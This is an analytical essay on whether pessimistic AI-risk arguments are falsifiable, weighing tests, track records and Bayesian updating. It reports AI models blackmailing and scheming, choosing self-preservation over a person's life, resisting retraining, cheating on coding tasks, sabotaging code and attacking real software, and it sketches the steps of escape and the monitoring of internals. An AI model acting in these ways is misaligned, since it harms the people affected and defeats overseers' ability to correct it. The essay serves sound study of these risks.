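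Faster AI progress also gives developers less practice at fixing problems. Developers who need six months to notice, understand and fix each problem would get about ten rounds of practice if AI took five years to go from occasionally resisting control to being able to overcome it, but only one if AI took six months.

### What would favor each side

Barnett and colleagues' view would gain support if developers fixed a flaw in one generation of models and it stayed fixed in several stronger generations without further work. It would also gain support if developers used tests on weaker models to predict, repeatedly and correctly, how often a new model would misbehave in real use. Either result would count for more if the models had many real chances to do serious but survivable harm and didn't take them.

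Yudkowsky's view would gain support if fixes kept working in one generation of models and failing in the next, or if new kinds of misbehavior appeared as soon as models could get away with them. A weak AI that tried to seize power and failed would help both sides, because it would confirm that such motives can arise and give developers a real case to study. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, grants that such a failure might be useful but says the book's title refers to an AI that would succeed.

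The evidence so far is mixed. Models have become more obedient, but newer ones can do more damage, as Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real people's software in July 2026. Its successors did better in tests, but investigators disagree about why.

Events have slightly favored the critics' view of how the world reacts. In the book, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann Hypothesis by the time its training ends. Its makers do no real safety testing, and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Kraus called such assumptions unrealistic. When people used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, a British government institute was already testing many leading models before release. That makes it less likely that people will build superintelligence without paying attention to the risks, but it doesn't show that the tests will work.

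### Copies that fail together

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so all copies share the same flaws. Aircraft of the same design also share flaws. Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same faulty flight-control function, but the two crashes came more than four months apart because each also required a faulty sensor on that particular aircraft. Authorities grounded the fleet after the second crash. Software can fail on many machines almost at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours.

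The worry with AI is that something could prompt many copies to seek power at once. Carlsmith writes that one AI system might be able to disempower humanity alone, or several might if they coordinated. They might also do it without coordinating, if enough of them sought power at about the same time. If a second system escapes from its developer six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they have much less chance of doing so if the escapes are days apart. A war could make seizing power more attractive to many systems at once, as could seeing another system try it.

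Shared flaws therefore make it harder to rely on learning from the first failure. But they don't require a new kind of evidence, since nuclear engineers already have to look for causes that could disable several safety systems at once. Testing also benefits from the similarity between copies, because what testers learn about one applies to the rest, at least in similar circumstances, while an employer can't learn as much about a whole workforce by interviewing one person.

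### Versions that change

A drug is the same molecule every year, so its safety record keeps growing. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* warns that models can go quickly from doing something some of the time to doing it reliably.

Suppose that escaping from a company's computers takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore produce a large jump in overall success. But testers can anticipate that jump by measuring the steps separately, which is a reason to test the steps as well as the whole task.

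Frequent changes to AI models are a good reason not to credit a new model with the full track record of an old one. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The 737 MAX was an updated version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades, but the function that caused the crashes was new to the 737.

### No disasters to learn from

Aviation regulators worked out their targets from accident records. No such record exists for AI takeover, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 1% or 50% is accurate. The lack of disasters so far isn't very reassuring, because no system has yet been able to cause one on that scale.

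Nuclear engineers also began without a track record. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they pulled out the last control rod in stages and compared the reactor's response with Fermi's predictions each time. Their first attempt succeeded, and they could trust the gradual approach because they already knew from physics that the reaction would grow slowly enough to control. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's aims change as it becomes more capable.

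Kraus suggests that the history of AI may be more encouraging than that of nuclear weapons, since so far it consists mostly of fairly harmless chat assistants rather than explosives. But a short and mostly harmless history is weak evidence about a system far more powerful than any in it.

### When waiting pays

These differences make tests and experience less informative about AI than about aircraft, especially for systems capable enough to exploit what the tests miss. Whether people should wait for better evidence also depends on the downsides of waiting.

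Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $L$, and that waiting a year costs a fraction $c$ of that and lowers the probability of catastrophe by $d$. Waiting then saves $dL$ on average and costs $cL$, so it pays when

$$d > c.$$

A year has to lower the probability by more than one percentage point if $c$ is 1%, but only by more than 0.01 percentage points if $c$ is 0.01%.

People can reasonably disagree about $c$. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If only people alive now count, and AI would save all of these lives as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would be nearly 1% as bad as extinction. If extinction would instead deprive humanity of 10,000 good years, and waiting would lose one of them, $c$ is 0.01%.

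$d$ is harder to estimate. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, that better evidence would let developers halve it, and that a year of waiting would produce that evidence with probability $r$. Then $d = 0.05r$.

| Chance that a year yields the evidence | Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | Does waiting pay if $c$ is 1%? | Does waiting pay if $c$ is 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|
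| 50% | 2.5 percentage points | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 0.25 percentage points | No | Yes |
| 0% | None | No | No |

Waiting is worthwhile if $r$ is above 20% when $c$ is 1%, or above 0.2% when $c$ is 0.01%. For a given $c$, the threshold is lower for people who think catastrophe is more likely. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. With a 99.5% probability of catastrophe and $c$ at 1%, waiting is worthwhile if there is just over a 2% chance that a year will produce evidence that would halve that probability.

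More realistic tests, or another year of practice on weaker models, count as much as a proof or an explanation of the model's workings if they lower the risk by the same amount. Waiting can also backfire. MacAskill leans slightly toward thinking that faster progress now is good, partly because it would alert society sooner. If he is right, $d$ could be negative. And if one company waits while its rivals don't, it may bear much of the burden and hardly change the risk.

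If nobody can ever meet a standard, $r$ is zero and people gain nothing by waiting for it, however terrible the catastrophe would be. They might still decide never to build the system. That would cost them everything good that it would have brought, and not just a year of it. Suppose that those benefits are worth a fraction $b$ of what the catastrophe would cost, and that the probability of catastrophe is stuck at $p$. Not building is then the better choice when

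$$p > b(1-p).$$

If the benefits are one fifth as large as the harm from a catastrophe ($b = 1/5$), people should build at a 10% risk and refuse at 20%, since building and refusing are equally good at about 17%. At a 99.5% risk, they should refuse unless the benefits are at least 199 times as large as the harm.

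## Does the demand make the pessimists' view unfalsifiable?

Anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.5% should refuse to build superintelligence on almost any view of its benefits. Critics complain that nothing people could observe would ever lower that figure, and they call the pessimists' view unfalsifiable. They use the word for at least four different charges:

- The theory predicts nothing before the disaster, so nobody can check it in time.
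- Pessimists would accept no evidence of safety that anyone could actually obtain.
- When AI systems meet a standard, pessimists replace it with a harder one.
- Pessimists count bad behavior as evidence of danger but don't count good behavior as evidence of safety.

A person could be guilty of any one of these and innocent of the rest.

### What Popper's test covers

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, so astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted it with the theory of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who drowns a child needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needed to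 prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both cases equally well, it doesn't help predict which will happen.

Falsifiability is a test for claims about the world, but a demand for strong evidence is a rule about what to do. A bank that lends only against collateral isn't claiming that every other borrower would default. Similarly, "don't run this system until you understand it" may be too strict, too expensive or impossible to obey, but no observation could contradict it.

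People who make the demand usually rely on factual claims, though, and some of these are testable. One is that a capable misaligned model would nearly always pass behavioral tests, which researchers can investigate by planting flaws in models. Another, the one critics most often call unfalsifiable, is that today's training methods give AI systems motives very unlike the ones their developers want.

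### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Matthew Barnett made the complaint in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's communications strategy. He thought AI was less than 20% likely to cause human extinction this century, and he believed several people at MIRI put the chance above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that someone who can confidently make such sweeping claims should also be able to predict something new about the years before extinction. He knew of no major prediction MIRI had made in 20 years that had come true.

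His 2025 essay with Erdil and Besiroglu uses this to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett and colleagues grant that it would be unreasonable to ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training works should have consequences for systems that already exist, and if it has none, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the book's method to theology because both involve reasoning at length about all-powerful beings that nobody has observed.

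Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced a species that likes ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely agree.

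The online supplement to the book does offer some evidence from real models. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they think reveal alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die, in an invented scenario, to preserve themselves.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
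- ChatGPT began to flatter people excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human. They point out that Hitler was a real person, and conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead. They add that such behavior is rare. Some of it also came from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which describes the experiments on blackmail and self-preservation, reports that the models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals and chose harm when the researchers closed those off. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

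S.K., who published a point-by-point reply to the essay, gives an example of behavior that is harder to find among people: OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also notes that Grok was corrupted unintentionally, after an employee merely told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Finally, S.K. argues that human drives would not be very reassuring in a superintelligence, since they also produced the Nazis.

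The six cases can't settle much, because neither side has defined "alien" or "human" precisely enough. Cheating on a coding task, for example, fits both. Barnett and colleagues also set aside the strange behavior that hostile prompts can provoke, arguing that a future superintelligence won't live among people trying to trick it. They may be right, but excluding the strangest behavior makes their theory of human drives hard to refute too.

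Lists of incidents also have a statistical problem. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so almost any theory predicts that some of their conversations will go horribly wrong. Suppose that cases like these six had a 99% chance of occurring if AI systems have alien drives and a 90% chance if they have human ones. Their occurrence then raises the odds of alien drives by only a tenth. If no such cases had occurred, the odds would have fallen by a factor of ten. So Yudkowsky and Soares's theory could have failed this test, but passing it is only weak evidence for the theory.

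### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues think that without specific evidence, nobody should believe AI systems are plotting to kill everyone. Similarly, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone, but he may also be generous or have many other reasons to share food, so nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that the systems' training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting.

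They are answering a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a model's insistence that it is friendly is little evidence of its internal state, because developers trained it over and over until it said that sort of thing.

The cookie analogy leaves out this training. If the company had fired every employee who failed to bring cookies, those who remained would all bring them, whatever they thought of their colleagues, so the cookies would be much weaker evidence of generosity. Poisoning would still be very unlikely, because few people are poisoners to begin with. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of trained AI systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every possible AI mind has aims that would be fatal to us if it had enough power, and the systems' friendly behavior doesn't show which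 view is right.

The coworker could also poison the office this afternoon, whereas S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over the world or live independently of people, so even one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. The lack of attempts is therefore only weak evidence that current AIs don't want to take over. It is still some evidence, because a clumsier system might have tried anyway.

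### Can a danger be real and give no warning?

People could refute the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by building superintelligence and surviving, or refute the opposite claim, that superintelligence would be safe, by building it and dying. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so neither claim has been put to this decisive test.

The two sides differ more when they make claims about a particular model. No single day of loyalty contradicts the prediction that a model will one day betray its operators, but one betrayal would refute the claim that it never will. A participant in an online discussion of Barnett's complaint compared this to the belief that Jesus will return, which isn't refuted by any day on which he doesn't, whereas his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he never will.

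Another participant replied that an uneventful day is still slight evidence against the belief, as long as the belief gave the predicted event some chance of happening that day. Enough such days would add up. Scientists usually weigh theories gradually too, and seldom abandon one because of a single experiment. So a claim can fail a strict reading of Popper's test and still lose support as evidence comes in.

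Yudkowsky answers that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. His defenders have good examples of this. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction when they can hardly observe its intermediate stages, and a person can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing any of its moves.

Critics give examples in which people who predict an outcome can also predict some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where telescopes will see it next month. People who predicted in early 2020 that COVID would infect millions within five months also had predictions for the second month. Barnett also pointed out that chemists are confident about how a reaction ends because they have strong theory and extensive evidence about how reactions settle. He had seen no comparable reason to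 think that AI must settle into one particular state, especially one in which everyone is dead.

The complaint that the pessimists' view is unfalsifiable seems right, but it shows less than the word "unfalsifiable" suggests. A bridge with a hidden crack may carry traffic normally until it falls, so a danger can be real without early signs. Their absence does make near certainty hard to justify. An engineer who is 99% sure the bridge will fall needs other evidence, such as measurements of similar cracks. The complaint is therefore much stronger against someone who puts the risk from AI at 99.5% than against someone who puts it at 20%.

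MIRI has made some predictions. One participant in the discussion drew from its first blog post, from 2007, a list of things that AI could do, such as making money, being charismatic and proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The last of these happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof made with AI. But claims about what AI can do someday are hard to prove wrong, because they set no deadline. They also support only the idea that intelligence is powerful, which an optimist can accept.

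The disputed part of the theory concerns what AI systems will want. A researcher who once debated Yudkowsky thought that Yudkowsky's central idea, consequentialism (roughly, choosing actions for their results), might be too vague to support reliable predictions. He compared it to George Soros's theory of how investors' beliefs and market prices affect each other, which explains much after the fact but predicts little.

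### What would change their minds?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a dated list of observations that would change his mind, though each has made statements that come close.

On the podcast Bankless in early 2023, Yudkowsky said it would be hard to align an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Nobody has come close to doing this. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5%, thinks it is the wrong thing to ask for. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) argues that nobody could raise a child to care about copying one strawberry and nothing else, and that AI systems most easily learn goals they have seen many people pursue. Pope would give an AI broader aims, such as following instructions and not disrupting things, and then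 have it work on the strawberry under supervision.

A worse problem with the strawberry test is that its evidence would come too late. An AI able to assemble living cells to order would already have the sort of technology that Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI to kill people with. By the time anyone could run the test, they would already have taken the risk it was supposed to help them assess.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares made a prediction that researchers can check on today's models. He expected that people who learned in detail how language models calculate their outputs would be horrified to find all sorts of coincidences and hacks, and nothing close to "caring about that target" when someone gives the model a target.

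Interpretability researchers have since found some odd mechanisms, including the two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59, which fits the part of Soares's prediction about hacks. The part about caring remains unsettled, partly because nobody has said what caring would look like inside a network. If researchers found that a model represents its users' interests, and that this representation governs its choices even in unfamiliar situations, that should count heavily against his prediction.

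In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares also limited his forecast of extinction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. So in principle, a different method or a much better understanding would change the forecast, but someone would still have to judge whether a method was different enough from modern ones.

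In another discussion, someone asked what evidence would convince Soares that AI systems were coming to care about human values and not merely to understand them. The questioner could think of nothing Soares would accept except near-perfect interpretability. Another participant, who was also worried about AI, wrote that he himself would accept a pretty good theoretical argument, such as the argument that animals usually care about their offspring because otherwise their genes would not have spread. This surprised the questioner, because optimists similarly argue that training selects for models that care about what developers reward. The participant replied that evolution keeps applying its pressure, while an AI can change its surroundings and so escape the pressure that shaped it.

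That may be a good answer, but he had named a condition and then explained why the nearest candidate fell short. To a critic, this looks just like changing the standard after somebody has met it.

### Have the standards moved?

The critics' best example is from 2007, when Yudkowsky described an imaginary wish-granting machine called the Outcome Pump. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. Critics read such stories as a prediction that machines would fail to work out what people mean. Language models do this very well, so these critics think the problem turned out to be easy and that pessimists then invented a new one about whether machines would care what people mean.

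Pessimists answer that the problem was always getting an AI to care about our wishes, and that a superintelligence would understand them perfectly and ignore them. The story fits whether the problem was understanding or caring, because the machine in it does neither. That makes it hard to show that anyone moved the standard, but it also supports a possibility that Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, that the old claims may have been vague enough to fit any outcome.

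Optimists have also changed their position. One participant in the falsifiability discussion recalled that MIRI used to say AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while nearly everyone else said it wasn't coming and would be harmless if it did. Many of those people now accept that it is coming and say only that it will be harmless. He found it frustrating to hear people who had been wrong about half of their claim call MIRI's view unfalsifiable.

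In 2024, researchers reported that Claude sometimes resisted attempts to retrain it to be more harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes a common complaint that worried people were playing "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose", because they would have treated either result as bad news. To them, an AI that fights back against people trying to turn it evil is capable of fighting humans, and one that doesn't fight back can easily be turned evil.

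Astral Codex Ten replies that alignment researchers had settled long before which result they would count as good. A 2015 entry in their wiki argued that AI systems should let people correct them, as did dozens of articles. Developers who find flaws in a model's values need to be able to train them out, which is much harder if the model hides the flaws or resists. By that standard, it would have been good news about one danger if Claude had accepted retraining, though the separate danger that bad people might do the retraining would have remained.

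### Why good behavior has to count for something

A rule of probability explains what was wrong with the game of heads and tails. Let $M$ mean that a model has hidden dangerous aims, and $B$ that investigators see it behave badly. Then

$$P(M)=P(B)\,P(M\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(M\mid \text{not }B).$$

A person's present estimate of the risk is the average of the estimates they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If seeing bad behavior would raise the estimate, not seeing it has to lower it. Someone who would become more worried after either result should already be more worried before the experiment.

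An incident can raise a pessimist's estimate of the danger by more than a clean year lowers it. Suppose she thinks a model has a 30% chance of having dangerous aims. She expects a year of investigation to have a 20% chance of catching such a model misbehaving, and a 5% chance of catching a well-meaning but clumsy one. An incident would then raise her estimate to 63%, while a clean year would lower it only to about 26.5%. The large rise and the small fall average out to no expected change because she thinks a clean year is more than 90% likely.

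So a pessimist may be reasoning well when she reacts strongly to an incident and only slightly to a quiet year. But the evidence from quiet years adds up, and after ten of them her estimate should be about 7% if each year's investigation is independent of the others. She could object that they aren't independent, since a model that deceives investigators one year can probably deceive them the next. Her estimate should still fall in that case, but more slowly.

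Yudkowsky and Soares's phrasing is compatible with this, because they say that a friendly manner is not very much evidence, rather than no evidence. Some worried researchers do count good news as evidence. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, one of them estimates the chance of scheming, meaning that an AI behaves well in training to protect its own long-term goals. For the first AI systems that could make alignment research ten times faster, the researcher might previously have said 25% and now says 15%.

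The reason was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning. It knows a lot about how developers train AI, it can plan, and it sometimes cheats. In 2022 the researcher might have expected such a model to scheme. But its written reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of scheming, even in a version that DeepSeek had not trained to make its reasoning look harmless. The researcher warns against revising beliefs only toward danger, and gives probabilities for six predictions that others can test.

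A commenter disputed the evidence, pointing to an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about what its graders would reward. The researcher agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training environments, since the examples came from tests that hint at rule-breaking. The researcher is still not an optimist, and in the same post calls 15% high and supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

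### One finding, and how far it should move each side

Anthropic's work on stopping its models from blackmailing people is a good test case for both sides. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of older Claude models. Its tests gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

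Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This training was much less like the tests, which required the model to act rather than just talk. Yet 3 million tokens of advice improved its test results as much as 85 million tokens of temptations, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. In other experiments, documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and further training did not undo such gains.

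Optimists can take some encouragement from this, but part of it should worry them. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, so its low blackmail rate was not a sign of good values. Kutasov and colleagues call such direct training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

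This result is harder for pessimists to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that there won't be a simple, predictable relationship between what developers think they are instilling and the preferences that develop inside an AI. In this case, what the model learned about giving advice also changed how it acted, in the direction the developers wanted. That is more likely if training can give a model a broadly good character than if it only teaches the model to pass particular tests.

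Suppose the result had a 60% chance of occurring if training can produce broadly good character and a 30% chance if it can't. Seeing the result should then double the odds that it can. A pessimist who started at 10% should move to 18%, and an optimist who started at 70% should move to 82%.

This need not change a pessimist's view of superintelligence much. If he thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving when such training works on today's models and 2% when it doesn't, his overall estimate rises from 2.3% to about 2.5%. He can reasonably call that change small, but not zero. To keep it that small, he has to defend the claim that success with weak models matters so little for strong ones.

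One commenter suggested that the training may instead have made the model more likely to think it was in an alignment test. The researchers used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it in pre-training, but they could still have noticed that it was artificial. Measuring how often a model suspects a test before and after the advice training would help to decide between the explanations. If suspicion rose sharply, pessimists could reverse most of the change they had made to their view.

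Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. More bad news followed within months, when *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. An optimist who raised his estimate in May because of the advice training should have lowered it somewhat after reading this. The size of that change depends on how hard the researchers had to look, since a determined search will find some failures in almost any model.

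### What evidence of danger would optimists accept?

Barnett and colleagues don't provide a list either. They complain that nobody catches AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which implies that catching one would count as evidence. They also take sycophancy and cheating seriously as risks, because existing systems already do these things. But they don't say how most of the possible evidence between sycophancy and a plot to kill everyone would count.

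Any single incident is easy to explain away. If researchers provoke bad behavior in an invented scenario, an optimist can say that the scenario was artificial. That objection doesn't apply to Mythos 5's attack on real people's software in July 2026, but an optimist can still say that the model was careless rather than malicious, that investigators noticed, and that newer models do better in tests. All of this may be true, but it would be more convincing from someone who had said beforehand what sort of incident they would not excuse, such as a model spending weeks, in ordinary use and without hostile prompting, working to prevent its developers from correcting it.

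Evidence from inside a model may persuade even fewer people. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned, imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and reports that a proposed action will have terrible consequences that the model probably intends. No human can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that such a report would persuade anyone to take a step as costly as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had a strong record.

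That is a forecast about people, and it doesn't show that they would be right to ignore the tool. But it creates a difficulty for the pessimists, who distrust good behavior and want to see inside the model before they relax. If Redwood Research is right, most other people will distrust what researchers see inside a model and won't worry until it behaves badly. Suspicious internals in a well-behaved model would therefore alarm mainly the pessimists, who were already worried.

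Redwood Research suggests using a model's internals to find behavior that people can understand. In an old example from image recognition, researchers studied how a classifier told whales from sharks and found that it associated features of baseballs with great white sharks. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a gray whale, the classifier labeled the whale a shark. People can be convinced by this result without understanding the network. Researchers who suspect a model of deceit could use its internals to find a situation in which it plainly deceives someone. They would have to avoid searching too hard, because a long enough search might make any model look misaligned.

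Another suggestion is for people to commit in advance. A company could promise to take certain steps if a detector goes off, or people who disagree about how worried to be could sign a binding contract, in effect a bet. This would also address the suspicion that people change their standards, since both sides would have written theirs down before seeing the result.

Even so, there is a limit to what behavior can reveal. AI systems can help people understand a subtle action, for instance by debating it in front of them, but Redwood Research expects that sufficiently capable systems could eventually do harm in ways that even a good debate would not make clear. Beyond that point, a misaligned AI could do harm without ever showing the understandable behavior that optimists are waiting for as evidence.

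### Which charges hold, and against whom

The charge that Yudkowsky and Soares predict nothing before disaster is about half right. They and their colleagues expected AI systems to deceive their makers and resist correction, and some models have done both. But many people who reject their conclusion also expected such problems. Yudkowsky and Soares differ in believing that nearly any AI trained by current methods would kill everyone once it could, and they have derived few predictions about weaker systems from that belief. Barnett and colleagues face a similar charge, because they expect gradual correction to keep working on systems far more powerful than any people have corrected so far.

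Yampolskiy demands 100% safety, which nothing can meet, so no obtainable evidence would satisfy him. Tegmark and Omohundro's view is easier to falsify, because they would accept a machine-checkable proof and they say what kinds of things it should prove. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a mature science of AI, which people might develop in time. Their view is still partly open to the charge of unfalsifiability, because they haven't explained how an outsider could tell that the science was mature enough, and Soares doubts that institutions could tell at all.

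Nobody has shown that pessimists as a group move their standards. The record on correctable AI is evidence against that charge, and the old stories about wishes are too ambiguous to support it. The researcher who lowered their estimate from 25% to 15% did not ignore good behavior, but a pessimist whose estimate didn't change at all after *Teaching Claude Why* would be ignoring it. An optimist who learned nothing from the attack by Mythos 5 would be making the same mistake about bad behavior.

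The demand for understanding or proof doesn't justify any of these charges. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and revises that figure with every new result could make the same demand. Her view would be falsifiable, though Nanda's complaint about isolated demands for rigor would still apply to her if she trusted a clean scan more readily than a clean test.
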